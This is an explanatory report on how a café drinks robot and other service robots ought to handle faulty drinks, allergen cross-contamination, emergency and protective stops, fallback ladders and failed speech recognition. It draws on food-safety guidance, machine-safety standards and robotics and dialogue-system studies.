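In its safe method *Food Hypersensitivity*, Britain's Food Standards Agency tells catering staff who make a mistake in an allergic customer's dish to "start from scratch with fresh ingredients". They must not just take out the offending ingredient and serve the rest. They should also clean work surfaces and equipment thoroughly before preparing that customer's food, and preferably use separate equipment. Cooking does not destroy allergens, so heating leftover milk with a steam wand doesn't make it safe.

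American advice is similar. Monroe County's *Food Allergen Notice* (2025) warns against shortcuts such as picking nuts out of a salad, and tells staff to wash, rinse and sanitise their utensils or change them. The US Food Code, a model set of rules for restaurants and shops, recommends washing, rinsing, sanitising and air drying. *Allergen Removal and Transfer Using Wiping and Cleaning Methods in Retail* (2023), a summary of research on kitchen surfaces, reports that this sequence removed allergens effectively and that dry wipes were less effective than wet ones. A robot that wipes its wand with a dry cloth between drinks would be using one of the less effective methods.

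When the robot automatically remakes a drink, it takes a new cup but pours the new milk from the same carton, froths it with the same wand and follows the same record. A cook remaking the drink would normally check the label first, and would probably ask what the customer had said about the allergy.

The agency's method also includes steps unrelated to making another drink, none of which a remake program performs. If a customer seems to be having a severe reaction, staff should leave them where they are, call an ambulance and mention anaphylaxis, send somebody outside to meet the ambulance, and help the customer get their adrenaline pen. Afterwards, staff should write down what went wrong and what they did about it.

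Customers also need to know about the risk before they order. Under the Food Standards Agency's *Allergen guidance for food businesses*, a claim that food is free from an allergen is a guarantee, and a business that cannot rule out cross-contamination should tell the customer. A café whose robot uses one wand for every kind of milk should therefore not promise a milk-free latte, whether it is the first drink or a remake. The robot's safest response to this customer's original order may be to decline it and call the employee.

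### What analysts of other robots found

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed hazard analysis of MammoBot, a prototype care robot with two arms. MammoBot supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays, when radiation prevents staff from holding them. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues worked with radiographers, engineers and lawyers to consider what would happen if the action at each step of a session was missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in its details. They then used STPA to look at mistakes by the radiographer and the patient.

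Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions, and people or software misreading the state of the system, rather than from a broken component. For example, after a retry or restart, the software may still hold old information and so identify the wrong stage of the session, which the team rated a medium hazard. A café robot could make a similar mistake if it began a remake with the previous customer's order still in memory.

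Just as the café robot may remake a drink, MammoBot may need to retake a poor X-ray image. The workflow then returns to adjusting and positioning the patient before another exposure. After any interruption, fault or unexpected movement, the robot must recheck the patient's posture and readiness and its own planned path before continuing. Stefanakos and colleagues recommend two independent checks of planned arm movements, in case a bug causes one to approve a dangerous path. The café robot could similarly check with the customer and check the carton again before it pours another drink.

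The analysis has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They worked from a model of the session and expert opinion, without a robot in clinical use. Their severity scale has only one level for non-physical harm, "annoyance", although they note that small annoyances can build up into real distress. They applied STPA only to human actions, so that part of the method would not have covered a command the robot gives itself, such as an automatic remake.

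Belzile and colleagues' assessment for construction sites deals mostly with physical dangers such as moving parts, live wires and heat, which is reasonable for a robot that drives around a building site. A café that copied its checklist would identify many of the hazards from the robot's arm but few of those from the milk. The owner can't rely on a standard to fill this gap automatically, because the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and on the hazards identified, according to *Physical AI*.

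*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the café's. It describes a program that examines a command before the robot acts on it, then authorises it, rejects it or defers to a person. The program considers harm from the outcome of a task, such as delivering a harmful substance, as well as harm from the robot's movement. Its language model is instructed to flag missing facts about the user rather than assume they are harmless, and if a missing fact is critical, the program prompts for it.

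In tests that included 230 commands, the program greatly reduced the number of defective commands that got through and still accepted most harmless ones. A café robot with a rule like this would not remake a latte until it knew whether the complaint involved an allergy. But the program depends on a description of the scene, so it would probably approve a remake from a container wrongly listed as oat milk.

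### Controls for the café robot

The ingredient check should come before every pour, including the first. The customer confirms the order and the allergy on a screen, and the robot scans the carton and checks it against both. If staff pour milk into other containers, they need a reliable way to identify what is inside, as the Food Standards Agency's *Allergen checklist for food businesses* also advises. Since a scan cannot detect residue, plant milks should have their own wand. If they have to share one, the robot can follow a rule from the safety instructions in *SafeManip* (2026), a set of tests for robots that handle objects, and treat anything that may be contaminated as unsafe until somebody has cleaned it.

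The complaint screen should have one button for "cold, spilled or not what I wanted" and another for "allergy or feeling ill". The second button should call the employee at once and not start a remake. If a customer whose order lists an allergy presses the first button, the robot should respond as if she had pressed the second, because "not what I wanted" may mean that the drink contains cow's milk.

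A complaint of illness or allergy should also lock the product line, so that the robot stops selling any drink that could share the cause. This lock is a wider version of the circuit breaker described earlier. If a customer reports cow's milk in an oat latte, the lock should cover all drinks made from the same container or with the same wand. It should also cover all orders that mention an allergy, since the robot may be recording them incorrectly. Other customers can still buy black coffee. If the arm is holding a hot cup when the lock takes effect, it should first put the cup down safely out of reach.

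The lock is worthwhile even if most complaints turn out to be mistaken, because the lost sales are small compared with the harm it can prevent. A one-litre carton fills about five lattes, so if the first customer complains, up to four more could receive cow's milk from the same carton. If the robot makes 30 drinks an hour and one in five contains oat milk, a 15-minute lock loses one or two oat milk sales, plus sales of any other drinks that use the same wand.

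Somebody should keep the faulty drink in a sealed cup, marked with the time and order number and stored well away from the counter. If the robot pours the drink down the sink, it destroys the best evidence of what the customer was given. The advice to start afresh applies only to what the customer gets. An employee who compares the cup, the carton and the order record may be able to tell whether the record or the container was wrong.

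Only a person should be able to lift the lock. The robot would have to use its order record and container list to decide that the danger had passed, and both are in doubt. The agency's checklist for managers already includes whether a responsible member of staff is available on every shift to handle allergy requests, and a café with a robot needs that person just as much.

This restart can also fail, because an employee with a queue at the counter may press the button without checking anything. Stefanakos and colleagues list skipped steps and too much trust in automation among the common errors in their analysis, and they do not allow a single action by one user to start anything safety-critical. The café robot could require the employee to scan a newly opened carton, confirm that the wand is clean and enter the cause. If the employee can't find a cause, the robot can resume service once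 the employee has replaced the carton and cleaned the wand, but a person should make the drinks for anyone with an allergy.

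## When stopping is not safe: standards and engineering tests

A lock stops the café robot from selling more of a suspect drink. Its arm may also need to stop, for example if a child reaches over the counter. Stopping became the standard safe response for machines because saws, presses and factory arms do most of their damage by moving. Once the power is off, such a machine brakes or coasts to a standstill and stays there without electricity, software or sensors. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this kind of safe state fail-passive in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

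Engineers can also calculate how reliably a machine cuts its own power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite one of the company's reference designs. Its emergency-stop button signals a safety computer, which opens two heavy switches to disconnect the motors. The calculated rate of dangerous failures for the whole chain is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use.

### Three ways to stop

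IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They matter to the café robot when its arm is holding a full cup:

| Category | What the machine does | Possible result for the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The arm jerks to a halt and coffee spills, or the gripper lets go |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts the power | The coffee stays in the cup, but the gripper may still let go |
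| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the power on | The arm holds the cup for as long as its motors and software work |

Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. According to *Physical AI*, the 2016 edition makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and a monitor checks that the machine stays still. A designer could also fit the café robot with a gripper held closed by a spring, which would keep hold of the cup in a power cut but would also keep hold of a trapped finger.

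### Emergency stops, protective stops and restarting

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a machine triggers a protective stop itself when a sensor detects danger, such as a hand breaking the beams of a light curtain. In the Siemens team's test area, the light curtain is the main protection and the button supplements it. Eide and Holt (2026) point out in *ARC-2* that ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, does not allow the button to replace other safeguards. A button works only if somebody notices the danger, knows where the button is and can reach it, and a café customer might meet none of these conditions.

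After either kind of stop, the robot in the Siemens test area stays still until an operator has cleared the area or released the button and then confirmed the restart on a screen. Releasing the button alone must not restart the machine. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, does let a robot resume automatically, under defined conditions, after a protective stop caused by somebody coming close. This makes sense when a sensor can confirm that the cause has gone, such as when a hand has moved away, but the café robot has no sensor that could confirm this after a complaint about milk.

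Even after a correct restart, the robot may not be able to carry on with its task. Ding and colleagues note that an interruption may leave the object the robot was handling in an uncertain condition. If somebody stops the café robot halfway through pouring, its program might continue from the next step and serve half a latte, or start pouring again and overflow the cup. The employee should throw that drink away before restarting the robot.

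### When a stopped robot is still dangerous

Stopping a robot is safe only if the danger came from its movement and it needs no power to remain harmless. A two-legged robot that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto someone. A care robot that stops while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair leaves the patient suspended, and cutting its power might drop them. Eide and Holt use this example to argue that the decision to stop needs its own risk assessment.

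A robot waiter that freezes while holding hot soup over a diner's lap keeps the hazard in place. A delivery robot that stops on a wheelchair ramp blocks people who need the ramp, and one that stops in front of a fire exit could lead to deaths in a fire. The same robot could wait safely for an hour against an empty wall, so the harm from stopping depends on where the robot stops and how soon somebody can move it.

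SAE J3016, a standard on driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue its journey. If a driverless car's sensors fail on a motorway, stopping in the middle lane could cause a crash, so the car should try to reach the hard shoulder. This manoeuvre also has risks. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a driverless car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

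A minimal risk condition is the least risky one the vehicle can still reach, whereas a safe state requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. A car that can get no further than the edge of an unlit tunnel reaches a minimal risk condition by stopping there, but its passengers are still in danger.

Eide and Holt propose a similar procedure for robots that lose their authorisation to work, for example because their behaviour has drifted from what a certifier tested. The robot switches to a restricted mode, slows down, and brings its current action to a safe intermediate point, for example by returning a patient to a supported position or putting a load on a nearby surface. It then asks a qualified person to take over, and makes a controlled stop if nobody does so in time. An immediate power cut remains available for emergencies such as a collision. The procedure is plausible, but Eide and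 Holt have not tested it, and they let whoever deploys the robot decide how much time to allow for each step.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Ding and colleagues tried to find out which part of a humanoid robot's stopping system engineers cannot yet certify. They built a 3 by 1.5 metre work area for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that picked up and put down a small cube beside a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side. The curtain, the button and the safety computer were ordinary industrial parts, and engineers know how to calculate their reliability.

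The problem arose after the stop signal reached the robot. In the reference design, the signal opens two switches, but in the humanoid it goes to a program on an ordinary computer, which tells the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill. Nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. The robot is safe only while it actively keeps its balance, so its safe state also depends on working sensors and a charged battery until help comes.

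A sudden stop can knock a humanoid robot off balance, so stopping it harder does not always make it safer. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put that foot down in a suitable place. The team put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds, most of it for the robot's own movement. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so a person could cover about 1.8 metres in that time. This is more than the shorter side of the work area, even before allowing for the robot walking towards the person.

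The team broke the robot's wireless connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the physical robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% (95% upper bound). The team has not yet reported how reliably the robot stops when somebody crosses the light curtain.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask a question that should come before any stop: "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" Their monitor, a neural network, continuously estimates the answer. If its confidence that the robot would survive falls too low, it can trigger the stop early, while a safe stop is still possible.

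To train the monitor, Sun and colleagues recorded a Unitree G1's positions and movements as it moved an object. They then loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator and triggered a stop at each. The stop counted as safe if the simulated robot reached an upright posture without falling or hitting anything. Most moments in a normal run are easy to classify, so the team took more samples from the kinds of moment the monitor had misjudged, which gave nearly the same accuracy with about 40% fewer simulated stops.

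On five new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor correctly flagged 94.1% of the unsafe moments but also raised false alarms in 30.0% of the moments when stopping would have been safe. Simulated stops determined which moments counted as safe or unsafe, so these figures do not measure how often the real robot would fall. In many of the unsafe simulated stops, the robot's upper body hit something while its legs stayed still, and the robot did not fall. These collisions happened because the program that carried out the stop did not account for nearby objects.

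A more cautious monitor mistakes more safe moments for unsafe ones. In one simulated test, a setting that caught 99.4% of unsafe moments recognised only 62% of safe ones. When the team made the simulated floor grippier, the monitor caught 75% of unsafe moments, down from 89%, because the robot tended to trip over its own feet as it braked. A café with rubber mats behind the counter would therefore need its own tests.

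Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety rating. That claim is too strong, because accuracy on simulated examples does not measure how often dangerous failures occur in use. Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor alone does not provide the evidence needed for certification. Three of the Siemens researchers co-wrote both papers.

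### Holding still or backing away

A robot arm bolted to a counter cannot fall over, but holding still may still be a poor response. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, compared four responses in simulation. An arm carried objects past a charged battery, and a metal object close to both terminals could cause a short circuit. A safety program examined each movement that the arm's AI model proposed. If the movement would bring the object too close, the program replaced it in one of these ways:

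- hold still
- retreat from the terminals
- make the smallest correction that the rule allows
- try a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original movement

The team counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals. These are the results for one of the three distance rules they tested, with 192 matched runs for each comparison:

| Response | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Movements rejected |
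|---|---|---|---|
| No safety program | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Try alternatives | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding still was much safer than having no safety program. Compared with retreating, however, it lowered task success by 0.28 to 0.30 across the three rules and did not measurably reduce the hazard rate. The two responses that stayed close to the original movement completed about as many tasks as retreating but left far more hazards, probably because they kept the object near the edge of the danger zone.

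The rejection rates may explain why holding still did so badly. Because the arm hasn't moved, the AI model is likely to propose much the same movement again, and the safety program rejects it again. This looks like an escalation loop in which each stop leads to another. It does no physical damage, but the task never gets done. Retreating changes the arm's position, so the next proposal is more likely to be accepted.

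The drawback of holding still differed between tests. In a second test, a different AI model controlled a robot carrying a bowl. Under the same distance rule, the robot completed as many tasks by holding still as by retreating. Retreating cut the hazard rate to 6.2%, while holding still left it at 9.4%, the same as with no safety program.

Retreating also depended on accurate measurements. Hazards rose more when the safety program's figure for the object's size was off by around 10 millimetres than when its figures for the terminals' positions were off by around 20. The size error is a common-cause failure, like the wrong order record in the café. If the object is larger than the program's figure, it is closer to both terminals than the program calculates, so every distance check is wrong.

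Cao and colleagues used no real batteries and measured distances, not short circuits. Their result should apply best to hazards that shrink with distance. For example, a café arm holding hot coffee near a customer's hand should probably back away if the space behind it is clear.

### Planning for a failure before it happens

A robot can also avoid positions where a failure or a sudden stop would be dangerous. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, give the example of a robot carrying hot soup past furniture and people. Instead of trying to predict when the robot will fail, they assume that it might fail at any point on its route and compare the consequences:

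cost of a route = cost of movement + w × (sum of chance of harm × severity)

The sum covers every point on the route and everything nearby that the robot, its load or the load's contents could hit. The chance of harm is the chance that a failure at a given point would affect a given object or person. The designer chooses the severity score, which is higher for scalding a person than for wetting a table. The weight w sets how much efficiency the robot gives up for safety. With a high w, the robot would carry the soup along a longer route to keep away from a child.

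The soup was only an illustration. In the test, a simulated arm carried a solid object over a table that held some items with a severity of 10 and others with a severity of 2. The team set w at 1 and ran each of four routes 60 times. The arm had a 25% chance of dropping the object on each run, so each route had about 15 drops.

| Route | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Average harm in the simulated runs |
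|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified route 4 as the safest, but a planner that minimised total cost would have chosen route 2, which did the most harm. Predicted and simulated harm were close for routes 3 and 4 and far apart for the other two. Luck may explain part of this, since there were so few drops. The estimate of where a falling object lands is also crude, because it relies on how much the objects' outlines overlap when seen from above.

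The idea is still useful without exact predictions. The café arm could carry full cups over its own drip tray and cross the counter only at the handover point. It could then stop at almost any moment without holding hot coffee over somebody's hand.

### A ladder of fallbacks

No single response suits every failure, so engineers often arrange several in a fallback ladder, which the robot tries in order until one succeeds. The ladder in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) has four rungs. The robot uses them when a fixed safety check has rejected every candidate movement.

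| Rung | What the robot does | Example in the café |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes in a way that engineers have verified in advance | The arm halts before it reaches a customer's bag |
| Back out | Reverses to the last position from which it had a permitted movement | The arm takes the cup back the way it came |
| Replan | Considers a larger set of movements | The arm looks for a way round the bag |
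| Call a person | Asks for remote control and saves its recent observations | The employee moves the bag |

The safety check also rejects any movement that would leave the robot unable to brake safely, so braking should always be available as the last fallback. This depends on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an unexpected load or a transparent obstacle could invalidate that model.

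The order of the rungs should also depend on what has failed. After a complaint about milk, for example, only the top rung helps. *Physical AI* recommends fallbacks that do not rely on the failed component. If the café robot's camera has stopped working, the arm should not back out, because somebody may have moved into the space behind it.

Zhong and colleagues tested their system in simulation, with 600 runs for each version. Without any safety check, the robot completed 54% of its tasks and had a collision in 18% of runs. A detailed safety check cut collisions to 4% of runs, but runs in which the robot got stuck rose from 12% to 17%. The full system, which also used an AI model to rank the permitted movements, completed 62% of tasks, with collisions in 3% of runs and the robot stuck in 9%.

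A robot with a low collision rate may still complete few of its tasks. One version, which chose at random among the permitted movements, had a collision rate of 7%, compared with 9% for a version that ranked movements without a safety check. But the random version completed only 31% of its tasks, while the other completed 59%.

For this reason, Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot reaches each rung, alongside its collisions. Their own results give only a combined fallback rate, 8% for the full system. In a café with 200 orders a day, a fallback on 8% of orders would mean 16 a day. The employee would barely notice if the arm solved most of them by backing out, but would be interrupted 16 times if they all reached the top rung. A café owner needs the separate figures to choose between two such robots. A sudden rise in calls for help could also reveal a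 persistent cause, such as a moved shelf.

### Standards and laws in December 2026

Several standards and laws bear on how a service robot stops:

| Document | Position in December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a replacement at the final-draft stage by mid-2026 | Safety of personal care robots, widened to service robots in the draft |
| ISO 31101 | Published in 2023 | Safety management by organisations that provide services with robots |
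| UL 3300 | Published | Fire, electric shock, moving parts and similar hazards in service, education and entertainment robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | In development | Industrial robots that have to balance actively |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive applies until then | Safety of machines sold in the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In law, with some high-risk dates deferred | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems |

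ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely fits a robot that serves the public. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the draft as covering personal and commercial robots, with requirements based on physical contact between robots and people. The draft also adds material on functional safety, which concerns the control systems that must work for a machine to stay safe. It does not cover industrial or medical robots.

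These standards may not cover a humanoid waiter. ISO 25785-1 deals with balance, but it is for industrial robots and is unfinished. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that no dedicated safety standard existed for industrial humanoids. They added that existing standards for industrial arms are based on the assumption that a robot can reach safety by stopping or losing power.

The Machinery Directive comes closer to addressing the harm a stop can do. It requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A machine must normally cut power to its motors once it has stopped. If it needs to keep the power on, the standstill must be monitored and maintained. The new Regulation keeps these principles. Both laws also have hygiene rules for machines that handle food, which should help with a steam wand that is hard to clean but not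 with a carton in the wrong place.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but Eide and Holt note that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has deferred some of the dates. The European Commission had proposed that the rules apply by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone high-risk systems and by August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply. A drinks robot would probably count as high-risk only if AI performed one of its safety functions, such as detecting hands.

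These documents mostly concern contact, movement, electricity and the ability to interrupt a machine. None appears to limit how often a robot may repeat a question, or to require it to check why a product was faulty before making another. The general duty to assess risks could still cover repeated questions and remade products if the manufacturer lists them as actions with their own hazards. A café chain could list them the same way under ISO 31101.

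## Experiments on asking the customer to repeat

A designer has to look to experiments instead of standards for guidance on repeated questions. Researchers have run these experiments for more than twenty years, at first mostly on telephone systems and later on robots.

### Non-understanding and misunderstanding

Suppose a customer orders an oat latte while the grinder is running. If the robot gets no usable meaning from what she said, the error is called a non-understanding. The robot can detect this error because it has nothing to enter in the order record, and it can ask her to repeat. If the robot takes "oat" for "hot" and records an ordinary latte, the error is a misunderstanding. Nothing prompts the robot to ask her to repeat, so she finds out from the drink, if at all.

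Speech software usually attaches a confidence score to its guess, and designers can have the system reject any guess below a set threshold and ask again. This turns some misunderstandings into non-understandings. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) studied a telephone system that booked conference rooms on a university campus. The system's threshold raised the share of utterances it treated as not understood from 10.1% to 17.2%. About 40% of the rejected guesses were correct, so those callers faced a needless question.

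The threshold was probably still worthwhile. In Bohus and Rudnicky's statistical model, a misunderstanding counted about 2.24 times as heavily against a successful booking as a non-understanding. If a non-understanding counts as 1 unit of harm, ten rejections prevent about 7.4 units (6 × 1.24) by turning about six misunderstandings into non-understandings, and add 4 units through four needless questions. For a customer with a milk allergy, a misunderstanding about milk is far more than 2.24 times as bad as another question, so the café robot should reject doubtful guesses about milk more readily than those about cup size.

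### Ten responses to a failed request

Bohus and Rudnicky recruited 46 people, mostly students and university staff, who each tried to make up to ten bookings in 40 minutes. They made 449 calls, with 8,278 utterances in total. For the control group, the system picked one of ten responses at random whenever it did not understand the caller. Without random choice, a response used mainly with difficult callers would look less effective than it was.

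The recovery rate is the share of attempts to recover after which the system correctly understands the caller's next utterance:

| Response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Give full help, including the state of the booking and what the caller can say | 58.5% |
| Briefly list what the caller can say | 56.5% |
| Repeat the original question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and list what the caller can say | 48.6% |
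| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Put the original question in more words | 37.7% |
| Tell the caller that it did not understand | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

Churi's "Could you repeat your request?" is the kind of response in the second-lowest row. Bohus and Rudnicky found no statistically significant differences among the bottom four responses, so asking callers to repeat worked about as well as saying nothing. Silence on the telephone may prompt a caller to speak again.

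The figures are rough because the system used each response only 46 to 90 times. It asked for a repeat 89 times, so the true rate for that response could plausibly be from about 24% to 44%. Even 44% is well below the 64.4% for moving on.

Moving on had two advantages in this comparison, however. The system could do it only at certain points in a call, which may have been easier ones. Moving on also counted as a recovery if the system understood the answer to the new question, even though the old one remained unanswered. For example, when the system could not tell whether a caller wanted a small or a large room, it started offering rooms one by one, and the missing answer no longer mattered. A café robot could similarly skip asking about cup size and pour a medium, but it can't skip asking about milk.

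Calls with many non-understandings often ended without the right booking. In a model fitted to 205 calls, the predicted chance of success fell from 90% to 52% as non-understandings rose from 10% to 30% of a caller's utterances. Preventing them might not restore all 38 percentage points, because callers whose speech was difficult for the system to process also had more misunderstandings, which do more damage. Native speakers of North American English completed 85% of their tasks, while other callers completed 44%.

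### When asking for a repeat works

About 62% of the non-understandings came from speech recognition errors, and roughly 30% came from requests that the system could not handle however clearly the caller spoke. For example, it accepted "cancel reservation" but not "erase reservation". Unlike a passing noise, this limitation is a persistent cause.

Bohus and Rudnicky tested whether a person could tell these cases apart. For a second group of callers, a human operator listened in and had one or two seconds to choose among the same ten responses. He chose the request to repeat most often, and its recovery rate rose from 33.7% to 53.0%, the only statistically significant improvement among the ten responses.

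The wording of the request had not changed, so the improvement presumably came from making it in the right cases. Task success rose from 31.6% to 57.4% among non-native speakers, while native speakers succeeded equally often in both groups. But only 12 non-native speakers took part in the whole experiment, and the operator was Bohus himself, who knew the system very well.

Software could not yet make the same choice. Bohus and Rudnicky tried to predict when each response would work from information the system had during the call, such as the noise level and the number of earlier failures. Their predictions beat a simple baseline for five of the ten responses, but for the request to repeat, they were no more accurate than always predicting failure. That result came from only 89 examples, so it doesn't show that the task is impossible. A café robot can also use information that a telephone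 system lacks, such as whether its own grinder is running.

Asking several times would only partly make up for a low recovery rate. If every request had a 33.7% chance of working, three in a row would recover about 71% of failed orders. The real figure would be lower, because the orders that remain after failed repeats are those with persistent causes. Bohus and Rudnicky also found that an error was more likely straight after another error.

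### How people speak after a failure

Asking customers to repeat themselves can make their next attempt harder to recognise. In *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (1998), Oviatt, Levow and colleagues asked 20 native English speakers to register for conferences and rent cars by speaking to a tablet. A hidden assistant acted as the speech recogniser, and a program inserted errors into about one entry in five. After each error, the participant had to repeat the entry.

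Oviatt and colleagues compared about 638 pairs of first and second attempts with identical wording. On the second attempt, speakers paused 44% more often, and their total pause time was 40% longer. The speech between pauses lasted 8.5% longer, and speakers pronounced consonants more carefully. They hardly raised their voices. This slow, careful style is called over-articulation, or hyperarticulation.

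People repeat themselves slowly and carefully because it helps human listeners. Recognisers of the 1990s matched sounds to stored patterns, which developers had mostly built from ordinary speech, so a careful "oat... milk... latte" could match less well than the hurried original. Oviatt and colleagues warned of a "cycle of recognition failure", in which an error changes how people speak and the change causes another error, which would be an escalation loop. Their experiment used no real recogniser, so it showed only that errors change how people speak. They relied on earlier studies for the claim that this change causes more errors.

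Later tests with real recognisers gave a weaker result. *The Impact of Response Wording in Error Correction Subdialogs* (Goldberg, Ostendorf and Kirchhoff, 2003) analysed 664 calls to nine telephone systems for booking travel. Over-articulation clearly raised the error rate of only one system, but most of the systems recognised frustrated callers less accurately. They also made more errors when callers repeated themselves word for word than when callers rephrased.

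Goldberg and colleagues found that errors became more common the longer a system kept asking for the same information. That fits an escalation loop, but it could also happen because callers with easily recognised voices move on after one or two questions, so those still answering the sixth are increasingly people the system could never understand well. The analysis adjusted for differences between systems and types of question, but not between callers.

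The wording of the system's question may also matter. When the system repeated its question exactly, 69% of callers rephrased their answer, compared with 79% when it rephrased the question. Getting more callers to rephrase should help, given how badly exact repeats of their answers did. If a café robot doesn't understand the answer to "What would you like?", it could therefore ask "Which drink can I make you?"

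Vertanen (2006), in *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections*, tested over-articulation more directly. He asked 24 people to dictate sentences to a computer that made simulated mistakes, then ran the recordings through three real recognisers. People over-articulated more when they corrected whole sentences, but error rates stayed about the same or fell. Dragon, a commercial product, recognised careful speech slightly better than normal speech.

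All three recognisers made more errors on corrections of a single word or phrase than on the same words within a full sentence, where the neighbouring words help to narrow down the possibilities. If the café robot fails to catch the type of milk and the customer snaps "Oat!", the robot may have less context than it had the first time. A robot that keeps track of what it has just asked can limit its guesses to the milks on the menu, which Vertanen's recognisers could not do.

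### What current recognisers still get wrong

Speech recognisers now make far fewer errors than they did in those studies. RoomLine, Bohus and Rudnicky's booking system, got about a quarter of the words wrong. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% for normal speech in a test of dictation systems that transcribe speech as it arrives. A café robot should therefore need to ask for far fewer repeats than a telephone system did in 2005.

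Over-articulation also seems to matter less. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) describes a test in which a computer voice spoke 72 phrases in several styles, some slower and clearer. The error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, differed by less than three percentage points between styles. This is only indirect evidence about the old loop, because a computer voice made to slow down differs from an irritated customer.

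The remaining errors are concentrated in particular voices, words and places. Sridhar and Wu (2025) found in *J-j-j-just Stutter* that Whisper did significantly worse on stuttered speech than on fluent speech, especially when speakers repeated sounds. In the dictation test, four systems left out 26% to 32% of whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. That test used only 16 whispered recordings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

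Speech recognition also makes more mistakes on unusual words. *PAREDA* (2026) tested Whisper's smallest model on recordings of people with various accents discussing language technology. The model got specialist terms wrong 46% of the time on average, compared with 8% for grammatical words such as "the". Larger models would probably do better. In a café, the unusual word is often the one that matters, such as the brand name of a plant milk.

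Echo in a room can also cause repeated recognition failures. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), Whisper's worst errors came mostly from recordings with strong echoes, where it confused similar sounds and transcribed "bat" as "bad". Asking a customer to repeat an order changes neither the echo from a café's tiled walls nor the customer's stutter. Recognisers now handle ordinary speech so well that a larger share of the remaining failures may have persistent causes like these, so the case against repeated requests no longer depends much on over-articulation.

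Heavy noise can also lead a recogniser to produce words that nobody said. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) compared several recognisers on noisy recordings that other software had tried to clean up. Whisper models left out the fewest words but added the most in the heaviest noise, sometimes repeating the same words over and over. A robot that receives a complete but invented sentence may accept it as an order, causing a misunderstanding where there would once have been a non-understanding and a request to repeat.

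### A restaurant robot that did not catch the order

Speech recognition that does well in a dictation test can still fail when people order food. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), 120 people ordered food from ARI, a humanoid robot, in a kitchen laboratory. ARI used Google's speech recognition and the language model GPT-4. Even in this quiet room, ARI failed to recognise about 10% of utterances, not counting those its microphone missed completely.

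Each participant met one of three versions of the robot. The basic version apologised and asked again when it did not understand. A second version also told customers what it had heard and what it had expected. The third explained at the start what it could do and warned that it might have trouble understanding them. Participants rated the third version higher than the basic one for enjoyment (3.93 versus 3.34 out of 5) and were more willing to use it again. The second version did not differ significantly from the basic one.

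Reimann and colleagues also looked at the five lowest-rated interactions with each version of the robot. Only two of the five customers got their complete order from the basic version, compared with all five from the second version and four from the third. These numbers are too small for firm conclusions, and recognition problems were not evenly spread across the versions.

In those 15 recorded interactions, the robot missed speech completely 34 times. A request to repeat cannot fix this kind of failure, because the robot does not make one when it has detected nothing. Customers of the basic version often looked confused and waited for the robot to react, while the robot was waiting for them. A light that shows when the microphone is on might prevent this.

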